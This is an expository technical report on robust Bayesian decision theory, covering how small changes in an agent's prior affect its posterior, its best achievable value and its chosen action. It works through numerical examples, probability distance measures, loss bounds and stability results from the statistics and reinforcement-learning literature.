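# How Sensitive a Bayesian Agent's Actions Are to Small Changes in Its Prior

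## Priors, posteriors and actions

In decision theory, a Bayesian agent gives a probability to each hypothesis it considers, revises those probabilities by a fixed rule when evidence arrives, and takes the action with the highest expected utility. The probabilities it holds before any evidence are its prior, and the revised ones are its posterior. The rule doesn't determine the prior, so two agents with the same goals and evidence can act differently because they started from different priors. This report covers how far apart the priors must be for that to happen and how much utility is lost when it does. Statisticians call the field robust Bayesian analysis. Watson and Holmes (2014), in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, trace it to papers by Robbins and Good in 1952 and say it was most active from the 1980s to the mid-1990s. Work on agents that act repeatedly in an unknown world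 comes mostly from reinforcement learning theory.

### From prior to action

Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, gives a standard example. One person in a hundred has some medical condition. A test comes out positive for 95% of the people who have it and for 5% of those who do not. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis H after evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

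For a person who tests positive, the numerator is 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095. The denominator is the total probability of a positive result, 0.0095 + 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.059. The posterior probability of the condition is 0.0095 / 0.059, or about 0.161. The calculation is easier in odds. Prior odds of 1 to 99, multiplied by a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.05 = 19, give posterior odds of 19 to 99.

Suppose a doctor must decide whether to treat the patient, and scores the outcomes from 0 to 1. Treating scores 0.8 if the patient has the condition and 0.9 if not, since treatment has side effects. Not treating scores 0.3 with the condition and 1 without it. At a posterior of 0.161, the expected utility of treating is about 0.884 and that of not treating is about 0.887, so the doctor does not treat. The margin, the gap in expected utility between the best action and the next best, is only about 0.003. Treating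 becomes better once the posterior passes 1/6, which happens when the prior passes 1/96, or about 0.0104.

### An agent that acts many times

The doctor decides only once, but an agent that keeps acting also has to consider what it will learn from each action. The theory for this case needs a few more terms, which Kim and Lee (2026) set out in *A Model-Free Universal AI*. At each step the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The history is the full record of actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy π is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, after every possible history. An environment ν gives the probability of each observation and reward after every history and action.

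To add up rewards over an unlimited future, the agent discounts later ones by a factor γ between 0 and 1. The discounted return from time t is

(1 − γ) × (r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …)

and the factor in front keeps the total between 0 and 1. The value of policy π in environment ν, written V(π, ν), is the expected return. With γ = 0.99, everything after the first 459 steps contributes at most 1% of the total, so the discount factor also sets how far ahead the agent effectively looks.

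The agent does not know which environment it is in, so it gives each possible environment ν a prior weight w(ν) and plans using the mixture ξ. The probability of any sequence of observations and rewards in ξ, given the actions, is the w-weighted average of its probabilities in the environments. Bayes' rule raises the weight of the environments that predicted the history well. The agent's own choices do not count as evidence. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) points out that the posterior weights do not depend on the policy, provided the policy gave some probability to the actions taken. The Bayes-optimal policy is the one with the highest value in the mixture. AIXI, Hutter's idealized agent, is this policy for a mixture over all computable environments, with weights from Solomonoff's prior, which favors simple environments. *From AGI to ASI* (2026)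 notes that AIXI is not computable.

Suppose a new drug cures 3/4 of patients if it is good and 1/4 if it is bad, as in another of Liang's examples, and the prior weight on "good" is 0.5. An old drug is known to cure 52% of patients. Two patients are treated one after the other, and the value is the average number of cures per patient. For the first patient alone, the old drug is better, because the new drug's predicted cure rate is only 0.5. But a cure with the new drug would raise the weight on "good" to 0.75 and the predicted cure rate to 0.625, and after a failure the agent can go back to the old drug. The Bayes-optimal policy is therefore to experiment with the new drug on the first patient, then use it again after a cure or switch to the old drug after a failure. This policy has a value of 0.536, against 0.52 for using the old drug twice.

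Hutter proves two facts about such mixtures in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*. The value of a fixed policy is linear in the prior, because it is the prior-weighted average of the policy's values in the separate environments. Here "try and then follow the result" is worth about 0.721 if the drug is good and 0.351 if it is bad, so moving 0.01 of prior weight from "bad" to "good" adds 0.0037. The value of the best policy is convex in the prior, so it never exceeds the prior-weighted average of the best values achievable in each environment. An agent that will be told whether the drug is good before it acts expects 0.635, compared with 0.536 for an agent that won't be told.

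### The posterior, the value and the action

A change in the prior can move the posterior, the value of the best policy, and the action by very different amounts. The doctor's problem, worked out for four priors and a positive test, illustrates this.

| Prior probability of the condition | Posterior | Expected utility of treating | Expected utility of not treating | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
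| 0.010 | 0.161 | 0.884 | 0.887 | Do not treat |
| 0.011 | 0.174 | 0.883 | 0.878 | Treat |
| 0.050 | 0.500 | 0.850 | 0.650 | Treat |
| 0.500 | 0.950 | 0.805 | 0.335 | Treat |

Between the top two rows, the prior changes by 0.001, the posterior changes by about thirteen times as much, and the best attainable expected utility drops by less than half a percentage point, yet the action changes. The action stays the same between the bottom two rows, even though the prior changes by 0.45.

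Most of the subject depends on distinguishing the posterior, the value and the action, because a theorem about one often fails for another. *Covariances, Robustness, and Variational Bayes* (2017) calls a posterior quantity robust to the extent that it changes little across the reasonable priors, and measures local sensitivity by a derivative. The derivative of the doctor's posterior exists at every prior and is about 13.6 at a prior of 0.01. The action has no useful derivative, because it is constant on either side of 1/96 and jumps at that point, where the two choices tie and the agent may choose either.

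A small change in an agent's prior can change a policy's value only slightly, but the change in the agent's action has no such limit. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the basic bound for value. If a quantity always lies between 0 and 1, its expectations under two distributions differ by at most the total variation distance between them, which is the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any one event. A policy's value under a prior is an expectation across environments, so changing the prior cannot change the value of any policy, or the best value, by more than the total variation distance between the two priors.

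In *Robust Bayesian Choice*, Stanca (2023) calls a decision problem "robust" if the best value changes continuously as the prior changes, and "strongly robust" if nearly optimal acts also converge to an optimal act. Stanca proves that a problem is robust when every act has bounded, continuous consequences and the set of acts is compact (roughly, any sequence of acts has a subsequence that converges to an act in the set). If there is also a single best act, the problem is strongly robust. Under these conditions, nearly optimal acts can therefore fail to converge only when two or more acts tie for best.

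### What "a small change" can mean

Whether a change counts as small depends on the ruler, and the common rulers disagree most about rare hypotheses.

**Total variation distance** (TV) runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions that put all their weight on separate hypotheses. When there are only two hypotheses, TV is the difference in the probability that the distributions give to either one, so priors of 0.50 and 0.51 on the same hypothesis are 0.01 apart. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, warn that some authors define TV as twice this number, so bounds that use that definition need rescaling.

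**KL divergence** from P to Q is the expected logarithm, under P, of the ratio of P's probabilities to Q's. It measures how much worse Q predicts than P when P is true. Swapping P and Q generally changes the value, which is infinite if Q assigns zero probability to an event that is possible under P. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation (TV) is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, so TV is small whenever the KL divergence is. The converse fails because a small TV puts no upper limit on the KL divergence.

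**A bounded ratio** is stricter still. Dividing the largest ratio of P to Q at any hypothesis by the smallest, then taking the logarithm, gives the Hilbert metric. For two hypotheses, this is the gap between the log odds. Cohen and Fausti (2023), in *Hyperbolic contractivity and the Hilbert metric on probability measures*, show that convergence in the Hilbert metric implies convergence in total variation and in a family of divergences that includes KL. Unlike the other measures, the Hilbert metric stays exactly the same when two agents update on the same evidence with the same positive likelihoods, because the update multiplies both sets of odds by the same factor (*Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces*, 2025).

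Three pairs of priors on two hypotheses show how much the choice of distance measure matters. The total variation distance between the two priors is about the same in each pair. All logarithms are natural.

| Probability of the first hypothesis under P and Q | TV | KL divergence of P from Q | Log-ratio distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.51 | 0.010 | 0.0002 | 0.04 |
| 0.01 and 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.036 | 4.6 |
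| 0.01 and 0 | 0.010 | Infinite | Infinite |

In the last pair, Q gives the first hypothesis probability zero, and no amount of evidence can raise that probability. Yet the total variation distance between Q and a prior that gives the hypothesis a probability of one in a hundred is very small.

**Contamination** replaces P by (1 − ε)P + εQ, where Q is another distribution and ε is small. It describes someone who trusts a prior but allows a small chance that it is badly wrong. In the doctor's problem, suppose P gives the condition probability 0.01, Q gives it probability 1, and ε is 0.001. The new prior probability is 0.01099, which is above 1/96, so contamination of 0.1% changes the treatment. Contamination by ε never moves a prior by more than ε in total variation. It can raise a hypothesis's probability from zero to ε, but it cannot lower any hypothesis's probability by more than a fraction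 ε of its original value.

Even so, small contaminations can cause unlimited losses when utilities are unbounded. Stanca repeats an example from Kadane and Chuang (1978) in which an agent guesses an unknown number and loses the square of its error. Its best guess is the mean of its beliefs. If the mean is 0 and the agent shifts 1% of its belief to the number 10,000, the best guess jumps to 100. Shifting a smaller fraction to a more distant number can move the guess even further, which is why most of the theory assumes bounded utilities.

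**Weak convergence** is the loosest of these senses. A sequence of distributions converges weakly to P if the average of every bounded continuous function converges to its average under P. On a fixed, finite list of hypotheses, this is equivalent to convergence in total variation. On a continuum of hypotheses, a sequence can converge weakly without converging in total variation. Suppose one prior assigns probability 1 to the hypothesis that a coin's chance of heads is 0.500, and another assigns probability 1 to the hypothesis that it is 0.501. Their total variation distance is 1, the maximum, because no hypothesis has positive probability under both. But if 0.501 is replaced by values approaching 0.500, the second prior converges weakly to the first. The original two priors are 0.001 apart in the Prokhorov metric, which expresses weak convergence as a distance.

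Bariletto and Walker (2026), in *On the geometry of weak convergence without total variation convergence*, give a smoother case, a sequence of densities on the interval from 0 to 1 that oscillate faster and faster around the uniform density. The oscillations average out, so the sequence converges weakly to the uniform distribution, but the total variation distance stays at 1/π, about 0.32. If an agent's utility varies continuously with the hypothesis, its expected utility eventually becomes almost the same under either distribution. But if a bet pays only when the true value lies where the oscillating density is above the uniform one, the chance of winning is 0.5 under the uniform distribution and about 0.82 under the oscillating one, however fast the oscillation.

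### Why the prior is never exactly right

All this would matter less if agents could get the prior right. Watson and Holmes quote the statistician James Berger's view that priors "can never be quantified or elicited exactly", especially in a finite time, and find that de Finetti and Savage, two founders of modern Bayesian statistics, made similar admissions. An expert can usually say that a quantity probably lies in some range, but many different distributions fit that statement. Wang, Evans and Nott (2025), in *Robust Bayesian methods using amortized simulation-based inference*, make the same point about ordinary statistical practice, where analysts choose some features of the prior arbitrarily because they don't know enough to settle them. They propose considering every prior whose density, up to a constant, fits between a lower and an upper curve, and reporting the range of conclusions.

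People choose some parts of a prior for convenience. Liang notes that the posterior often has no closed-form expression outside special cases such as normal distributions. This gives people a reason to pick a normal prior whether or not they believe in it.

Estimating the prior from data helps only up to a point. If the doctor's figure of 1% came from 20 cases in a random sample of 2,000 people, its standard error would be about 0.2 percentage points. The prior at which the treatment changes is only 0.04 percentage points from 1%, so a sample that most people would consider decent is still too small to determine which treatment to choose.

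Limited computation also introduces error. An agent that updates a mixture directly has to revisit every environment at every step, and *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010) identifies this as the main practical difficulty with mixtures. Real systems therefore restrict the class of environments or approximate the posterior. If every hypothesis gives the evidence nonzero probability, an approximate posterior leads to the same next action as an exact posterior from a somewhat different prior. As evidence accumulates, agents with different priors often come to make similar predictions, an effect called merging of opinions, but an agent has to choose its early actions before this happens.

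## Why a small change in the prior can change the best action

The simplest case is an agent that chooses once, from a finite list of actions, before it has any evidence. (An agent with evidence uses its posterior in the same way.) Let u(a, θ) be the utility of action a if hypothesis θ is true, on a scale from 0 to 1. The expected utility of a under the prior P is

U(a, P) = Σ P(θ) × u(a, θ)

summed over the hypotheses. Like the value of a fixed policy, U(a, P) is linear in the prior. With two hypotheses, each action's expected utility is a straight line when plotted against the probability of one of them.

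The agent takes the action whose expected-utility line is highest at its prior, so the best achievable expected utility, V(P) = max U(a, P), follows the highest line at each P. V(P) has a corner where the highest line changes, but it doesn't jump, because the two lines have the same height where they cross. The best action switches at each corner and stays the same between corners.

With more hypotheses, action a is best wherever U(a, P) ≥ U(b, P) for every rival b. Each condition is a linear inequality in P, so the region where a is best is convex and has flat borders. For example, if two experts would both treat a patient, so would an agent whose prior is any weighted average of theirs. *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences* (Gradwohl, Hu and Smorodinsky, 2026) uses the same regions and allows a region to be empty when its action is not best under any beliefs.

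### Two bounds

Suppose P is the right prior but the agent uses Q. Let a_P and a_Q be the best actions under each. The expected utility that the agent gives up, judged by P, splits into three parts:

U(a_P, P) − U(a_Q, P) = [U(a_P, P) − U(a_P, Q)] + [U(a_P, Q) − U(a_Q, Q)] + [U(a_Q, Q) − U(a_Q, P)]

The middle bracket is zero or negative because a_Q is the best action under Q. Each outer bracket is at most TV(P, Q), by the earlier bound on value. The loss is therefore at most 2·TV(P, Q).

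The factor of 2 cannot be lowered in general. Suppose an agent can bet on A or on B, and a correct bet pays 1. If Q(A) = 0.5, the bets tie and the agent may choose B. If P(A) = 0.51, betting on B has an expected utility of 0.49 under P, while betting on A has 0.51. The agent therefore loses 0.02 in expected utility when the total variation distance between P and Q is only 0.01.

The same reasoning shows when the best action can't change. Let m be the margin under P. Moving from P to Q reduces a_P's lead over any rival by at most 2·TV. That lead is at least m under P, so a_P stays best as long as TV is below m/2.

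This guarantee is often conservative. After a positive test, the doctor in the earlier example has a posterior of 0.161 and a margin of 0.00339, so the guarantee covers changes in the posterior of up to 0.0017. The best action doesn't change until the posterior reaches 1/6, which is 0.00565 away. The guarantee allows for one action's advantage over another to range from −1 to 1, but the advantage of treating over not treating ranges only from −0.1 without the condition to 0.5 with it. For two actions and two hypotheses, the exact distance to the switch is the margin divided by the width of that range, here 0.00339 / 0.6 = 0.00565.

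When the actions form a continuum, there is usually no gap between the best and the next best, so the margin argument does not apply. The loss bound still applies and can often be improved. If an agent estimates a number between 0 and 1 and its loss is the squared error, its best estimate is the mean of its beliefs. The means under P and Q differ by at most TV, and the extra expected loss is the square of that difference. A TV of 0.01 therefore increases the expected loss by at most 0.0001, while the general bound is 0.02.

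### Small on average, large in each world

Consider a safe action that always pays 0.5 and a risky action that pays 1 in world A and 0 in world B.

| Action | Payoff in A | Payoff in B | Expected payoff if P(A) = 0.501 | Expected payoff if P(A) = 0.499 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Risky | 1 | 0 | 0.501 | 0.499 |

Moving P(A) from 0.501 to 0.499 changes the best action from risky to safe. Under the first prior, this switch lowers the expected payoff by 0.001, which is within the bound of 2 × 0.002 = 0.004. The safe action's payoff is 0.5 lower than the risky action's in world A and 0.5 higher in world B. The expected loss is small only because these differences almost cancel: 0.501 × 0.5 − 0.499 × 0.5 = 0.001.

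So the bound holds on average over the prior, but it puts no useful limit on the loss in the actual world. Repeating the choice helps only if the worlds vary. Suppose a thousand agents all choose the safe action when the first prior is right. If each faces a separate world drawn from that prior, their expected total loss is 1, and the actual total is usually within about 30 of that. If they all share one world, their total is either a loss of 500 or a gain of 500.

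### The distance to a different decision

Operations researchers turned these ideas into a practical test in the 1960s. Isaacs (1963), in *Sensitivity of Decisions to Probability Estimation Errors*, derived an expression for how sensitive a choice is to errors in the probabilities. Fishburn, Murphy and Isaacs (1968), in *Sensitivity of Decisions to Probability Estimation Errors: A Reexamination*, gave an iterative algorithm for finding the smallest change in the probabilities that makes a different action best.

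This distance doesn't show how much the agent would gain by switching actions. Pierce and Folks (1969), in *Sensitivity of Bayes Procedures to the Prior Distribution*, instead looked for the nearest prior under which switching would reduce expected loss by a fixed amount ε. Under any nearer prior, the original decision is "ε-Bayes", meaning that its expected loss is within ε of the lowest possible. In the safe-or-risky choice, an agent with P(A) = 0.501 is only 0.001 away from a prior where the best action changes. But if ε = 0.01, the nearest prior where switching gains that much is P(A) = 0.49, at a distance of 0.011. For any problem with utilities between 0 and 1, the loss bound implies that this distance is at least ε/2 in TV.

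Jansen and Schollmeyer (2026), in *Robust Bayes Acts under Prior Perturbations*, use linear programming to compute two numbers for each action in a finite problem. The "robustness radius" is the largest change to the prior under which the action stays best, and the "contamination need" is the smallest change that could make it best. They use these numbers to compare six investment portfolios based on historical returns. For the risky action at P(A) = 0.501, mixing the prior with a distribution that puts all its weight on B makes the two actions tie once that distribution's share of the mixture, ε, reaches 0.001 / 0.501, or about 0.2%.

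Whether a small change in beliefs matters can depend on how much extra loss is tolerated. *Decision-Sufficient Posterior Approximation* (Plummer, 2026) fixes a target posterior and measures how far, in KL divergence, an approximation must move before its best action adds more than a chosen tolerance to the expected loss under the target. For a guess between two classes with a loss of 1 for a wrong answer, choosing the less likely class adds |2η − 1| to the expected loss, where η is the target probability of one class. If η is 0.501, the added loss is 0.002. With zero tolerance, an approximation that starts at 0.501 needs to move only about two millionths in KL divergence to reach the tie between the classes. With a tolerance of 0.002 or more, both guesses are acceptable, so no approximation can fail.

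### When values and actions converge

Other results concern the limit as the agent's prior approaches the right one. Kihlstrom (1971), in *The Use of Approximate Prior Distributions in a Bayesian Decision Model*, gave conditions under which the decision and its expected utility both converge to the optimal ones.

In *Stable Decision Problems*, Kadane and Chuang (1978) studied the extra loss an agent incurs by using the wrong prior. They considered two sequences of priors that both converge weakly to the same prior, with the agent choosing a nearly best decision under one sequence while the other is correct. They called the problem "strongly stable" if the agent's extra expected loss always shrinks to zero. (Their full definition also allows small errors in the loss function.) They proved that the problem is strongly stable for every limiting prior if the loss is bounded and varies continuously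 with the unknown quantity, uniformly across decisions.

Continuity matters because weak convergence lets probability move across a threshold. Kadane and Chuang (1976), in the technical report version of *Stable Decision Problems*, consider a choice between two decisions, where one is right if an unknown number is at most a and the other is right if it is above a. Suppose each mistake has a loss of 1, and the number is below a with probability 0.3, exactly a with probability 0.4, and above a with probability 0.3. An agent with this prior chooses "at most a". If the right prior puts the middle 0.4 slightly above a instead, that decision has an expected loss of 0.7, and the other has 0.3. The extra loss is 0.4 however small the shift. The TV distance between these priors is also 0.4, so the extra loss is within the 2·TV bound. If no probability is exactly at a, the problem is strongly stable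 even when the two decisions tie, because near a tie either one is almost as good as the other.

Stanca's result that nearly optimal acts converge requires a unique best act, unlike the result on the best value. The safe-or-risky choice shows why, because its two actions tie at P(A) = 0.5. As n grows, the priors 0.5 + 1/n and 0.5 − 1/n both approach 0.5, and so does the best value under each, but the best action is always risky along one sequence and always safe along the other.

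When the best action is unique and the choice is continuous, a small change in the prior may move the action only slightly. In one of Stanca's examples, an investor with logarithmic utility divides wealth between a safe asset that pays 1/3 and a risky asset whose payoff is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The best share for the risky asset is about 71.6%. If the investor moves 1% of the probability to a payoff of exactly 1, the best share rises to about 72.6%. *Bayesian Robustness and Stability* (Kadane and Srinivasan, 1996) proves more generally that if an estimation problem is stable and its loss is smooth and strictly convex, the best estimate has a derivative with respect to the prior, under some technical conditions.

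Even when the best action is unique, an agent may need a very accurate prior to choose it. At P(A) = 0.501, the risky action is the unique best action, so the best actions for priors approaching 0.501 converge to it. But only priors above 0.5 guarantee the same choice. For an agent that can't specify its probabilities to within 0.001, the size of the gap between 0.501 and 0.5 matters more than uniqueness.

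### Unbounded losses

The guarantees so far that hold for every prior require bounded utilities or losses, so they fail for squared error on the whole real line. If we start from a normal prior with mean 0 and move probability 1/n to the point n², the new prior converges to the original even in total variation as n grows, but its mean, which is the best estimate, is n. The best estimate therefore goes to infinity, and the best achievable expected utility goes to minus infinity. The earlier example of an estimate that jumped from 0 to 100 is the case n = 100. The 1976 report by Kadane and Chuang uses a milder version, which moves probability 1/n to the point n.

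| n | TV between the priors | Best estimate, mass moved to n | Extra loss from keeping 0 | Best estimate, mass moved to n² | Extra loss from keeping 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

Even in the milder version, the extra loss never shrinks. Kadane and Chuang conclude that squared-error loss on the real line is unstable for every prior with a finite variance. But if the unknown number must lie in a closed, bounded interval, the same loss function is strongly stable.

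Kadane and Srinivasan cite a theorem by Salinetti that, under a mild continuity condition, a problem is stable exactly when every sequence of priors converging to the original one has nearly best decisions that stay within a bounded range. The n² example is unstable because its nearly best decisions grow without bound.

The choice can be stable even when the loss is unbounded. If the loss is the absolute error, the best estimate is the median. Moving 1% of a standard normal prior to the number 10,000 raises the median only from 0 to about 0.013, and keeping the old estimate instead of the new one adds less than 0.0001 to the expected loss. The expected loss of the best estimate still jumps from about 0.8 to about 101, but changing the estimate can prevent almost none of that increase. Absolute error is therefore stable in Kadane and Chuang's sense, even though the lowest achievable expected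 loss isn't continuous in the prior.

### Does a switch between near-equal actions matter?

In the safe-or-risky example, the switch does little harm if the agent's utilities are bounded and the only thing at stake is its own expected utility under a prior close to the one it used. By the loss bound, an agent that is almost indifferent then loses almost nothing by choosing either action, so it has little reason to spend effort refining its prior near a tie.

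Watson and Holmes give a realistic example, the choice of a breast-cancer screening schedule with a starting age between 55 and 69 and an interval between 9 and 24 months. The best schedule started at 59, with a screen every 15 months, and the runner-up started at 55 with the same interval. Similar schedules had almost the same expected loss, so small changes to the model were enough to change which one was best. In their terms, the problem was "loss robust", meaning that small changes to the model leave the best action's expected loss about the same, but not "decision robust", which would mean that such changes also leave the best action in place.

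A health service planning for a whole population could reasonably pick any of the leading schedules, but the choice may matter a great deal for an individual woman. Most women in the model never develop the clinical disease and bear only the burden of the screens, while the disease counts as a thousand times worse than one screen. If a tumor first becomes detectable at 57, a schedule that starts at 55 may find it two years before one that starts at 59 could.

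The reply also fails for other people whose interests differ from the agent's. In an example from Gradwohl and colleagues, a job candidate is qualified with probability 0.5, and a recruiter can reject the candidate or offer a short or long contract. The candidate values rejection at 0, the short contract at 0.1 and the long contract at 1. If the candidate is qualified, the recruiter is almost indifferent between the two contracts. If the recruiter is exactly indifferent and breaks the tie in the candidate's favor, the candidate can expect a payoff of 0.5. If the recruiter values the long contract slightly less than the short one, the long contract is never the best choice and the candidate's expected payoff falls below 0.1.

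That example varies the recruiter's utilities, but the same numbers also show the effect of a small change in beliefs. If the long and short contracts are exactly tied for a qualified candidate, the long contract is best only if the recruiter is certain that the candidate is qualified. At a probability of 0.999, the short contract is better for the recruiter by just 0.00043, and the candidate's payoff drops from 1 to 0.1. Gradwohl and colleagues prove that for generic utilities, the sender's payoff becomes predictable as uncertainty about the receiver shrinks to zero, so such failures are exceptional. But like the result about unique optima, this one concerns a limit, and an error of fixed size can still be large enough to change the best action.

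An observer who knows only that P(A) is between 0.499 and 0.501 can predict the agent's best expected payoff to within 0.001, but not whether it will take the safe action or the risky one. Even if the expected loss from one decision is small, the total loss may be large when such losses add up over many steps or when the action rules out later choices.

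## How data enlarge or shrink a difference between priors

If two doctors have priors of 0.010 and 0.011 for the condition, a positive test widens the gap between them from 0.001 to about 0.013, as in the earlier table. After a negative test the posteriors are 0.00053 and 0.00059, and the gap shrinks to about 0.00005. The difference in log odds stays at 0.096 in both cases, but the same difference in log odds corresponds to a much larger difference in probability near 0.5 than near 0 or 1.

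A positive result is also rare. The first doctor gives it a probability of 0.059, so the expected gap after the test is 0.059 × 0.0134 + 0.941 × 0.00005, or about 0.0008, which is slightly less than the gap before the test.

### When the prior hardly matters

Kadane and Srinivasan credit early work on prior sensitivity to Edwards, Lindman and Savage (1963), who described a common situation called stable estimation. In this situation, the likelihood is far higher in one small region than elsewhere, the prior density is nearly constant within that region, and the prior density outside it is not high enough to make up for the low likelihood there. The posterior is then almost the same as the likelihood rescaled to sum to 1, so any two priors that meet these conditions lead to nearly the same posterior.

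For example, one agent has a uniform prior over a coin's chance of heads, θ, and another has a prior with density 2θ. The TV between these priors is 0.25. After 600 heads in 1,000 flips, the posterior means are 0.5998 and 0.6002, and the TV between the posteriors is only 0.01.

Diaconis and Freedman proved in 1986 that, under certain regularity conditions, the choice of prior becomes irrelevant in large samples. *Stein's Method Meets Computational Statistics* (2021) reviews later bounds on the distance between the posteriors from two priors at a fixed sample size. These bounds use the Wasserstein distance, which is the least average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For the mean of normally distributed data, the bounds comparing a normal prior with a flat prior shrink in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of observations, and are smaller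 when the normal prior is centered closer to the sample average.

Suppose the normal prior has mean 0 and variance 1, and 100 observations with variance 1 average exactly 1. The posterior mean is then 0.990 under the normal prior and 1 under the other. Each posterior has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so the total variation distance (TV) between them is about 0.04. As the number of observations n grows, TV falls as 1/√n, more slowly than the Wasserstein distance, because the posteriors narrow while they approach each other.

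These results depend on how the priors behave near the values that the data favor. A bounded ratio gives a guarantee for every data set. Suppose the ratio of one prior to the other is at most r times as large at any hypothesis as at any other. The same is then true of the posteriors, because the Hilbert metric between two agents doesn't change when they update on the same evidence. Their odds on any event differ by at most a factor of r, so their probabilities differ by at most

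(√r − 1) / (√r + 1)

With r = 1.1, no data set can make the two agents' probabilities for any event differ by more than 0.024. With r = 100, the limit is 0.82, which is too large to help much. If a hypothesis has zero probability under one prior but not the other, there is no useful limit.

A small TV between the priors gives a weaker guarantee, which holds on average over the data. Write P_x and Q_x for the posteriors after data x, and draw x with the probabilities that P predicts. Then

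E[TV(P_x, Q_x)] ≤ 2·TV(P, Q)

The proof compares joint distributions over hypotheses and data. Both agents use the same likelihoods, so their joint distributions are exactly as far apart as their priors. Replacing Q's predictions of the data with P's, while keeping Q's posteriors, moves Q's joint distribution by the TV between the two sets of predictions, which is at most TV(P, Q). The modified distribution differs from P's joint distribution only in its posteriors, so the distance between them is the expected TV between the two agents' posteriors when the data follow P's predictions. By the triangle inequality, this expected TV is at most 2 TV(P, Q).

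This limits how often the agents' best actions differ. Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1 and one agent has a posterior margin of at least 0.1. By the earlier margin result, the other agent's best action can differ only if the TV between their posteriors is at least 0.05. If the TV between the priors is 0.001, the expected TV between the posteriors is at most 0.002. The probability that the data leave such a margin and the best actions still differ is therefore at most 0.002 / 0.05, or 4%.

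### When data magnify a small difference

Some data can still magnify a small difference enormously. Suppose an agent puts ε = 0.01 on a hypothesis H that predicted the observed data with certainty, and the remaining 0.99 on hypotheses that gave those data a probability of 0.001. The posterior probability of H is

0.01 × 1 / (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.001) = 0.01 / 0.01099 ≈ 0.91

A second agent gives H a probability of zero and otherwise has the same prior, scaled up to sum to 1. The priors are 0.01 apart in TV, and the posteriors are 0.91 apart.

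This is consistent with the average bound. The second agent assigns these data a probability of 0.001, so the expected gap under its predictions is about 0.0009. The first agent assigns them a probability of 0.011, which gives an expected gap of 0.01. But if H is true, the data are certain to arrive, and the gap will be 0.91. The average bound therefore doesn't rule out a large gap in a world that the prior treats as unlikely.

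The general formula treats the contamination as one more hypothesis. Let m_P(x) and m_Q(x) be the probabilities that P and Q give to the data before they arrive. The posterior from the contaminated prior (1 − ε)P + εQ is (1 − λ)P_x + λQ_x, where

λ = ε·m_Q(x) / [(1 − ε)·m_P(x) + ε·m_Q(x)]

For very small ε, λ is about ε × m_Q(x) / m_P(x). A contamination therefore gains the most weight when it gave high probability to data that were improbable under the original prior. *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures* (2015) writes the ratio of a hypothesis's posterior probability to its prior probability as the same kind of fraction, and connects robustness with prior-data conflict, in which the data are surprising under the prior.

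A low probability of the data isn't enough by itself, since any particular sequence of 1,000 coin flips is improbable under most hypotheses. The comparison with the best-fitting hypothesis matters. Sprungk (2019), in *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems*, scales the likelihood so that it never exceeds 1 and writes Z for its average under the prior P. He proves that

TV(P_x, Q_x) ≤ (2 / Z) × TV(P, Q)

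The factor of 2 disappears if Z is the larger of the two priors' averages. Suppose Q has the larger average, Z_Q. For a hypothesis with likelihood L, Q's posterior minus P's is L × (Q/Z_Q − P/Z_P), which is at most L × (Q − P)/Z_Q. Since L is at most 1, summing over the hypotheses where Q_x is higher gives at most TV(P, Q)/Z_Q. In the example, this bound is 0.01 / 0.01099, which equals the gap of 0.91.

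*On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2015) uses a similar calculation as an example of robustness. A bag holds 102 coins, of which one always lands heads and the rest are fair. Someone draws a coin at random and gets ten heads in ten flips, so the probability that it is the unfair coin is again about 0.91. If the person had thought there were 100 coins, the answer would still be about 0.91, because 1/100 is only 2% larger than 1/102. But someone who thought all 102 coins were fair would answer zero, although that prior is less than 0.01 away from the original in TV.

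### Ranges over a class of priors

*Prior Influence in Bayesian Statistics* (Lavine, 1987) quotes James Berger's statement of the robust Bayesian position that an answer is good only if every reasonable model and prior would give approximately the same one. To apply this standard, a statistician chooses a class of priors and finds the lowest and highest posterior values they produce. *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors* (Berger and Berliner, 1986) studies the range of a set's posterior probability when the class contains all contaminations of a base prior, or only contaminations with certain shapes.

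If any contamination is allowed, the extremes follow from the formula for λ. Let A be an event with posterior probability p under the base prior, and let m be the probability of the data under that prior. To make A as probable as possible, the contamination should put all its weight on the hypothesis in A with the highest likelihood, L_A. To make A as improbable as possible, it should do the same outside A, where the highest likelihood is L_B. The range is therefore

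from (1 − ε)mp / [(1 − ε)m + εL_B] to [(1 − ε)mp + εL_A] / [(1 − ε)m + εL_A]

For the doctor who starts at 0.01 and sees a positive test, a contamination of 1% gives posteriors from 0.160 to 0.278. Almost all of this range lies above the original posterior of 0.161, because a positive result is 19 times as likely with the condition as without it. Treatment is the better choice above 1/6, which falls within the range, so the range does not determine whether to treat.

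More data can make these ranges wider. Suppose the base prior for an unknown mean is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and n observations with variance 1 average exactly 0. The agent computes the central 95% posterior interval under this prior. Moving 1% of the prior probability to a point just outside the interval lowers the interval's posterior probability to 0.94 when n is 100, 0.83 when n is 10,000 and 0.38 when n is a million. As n grows, the interval narrows and the base prior gives less probability to the region around it, so a spike at the interval's edge predicts the data increasingly well relative to the base prior.

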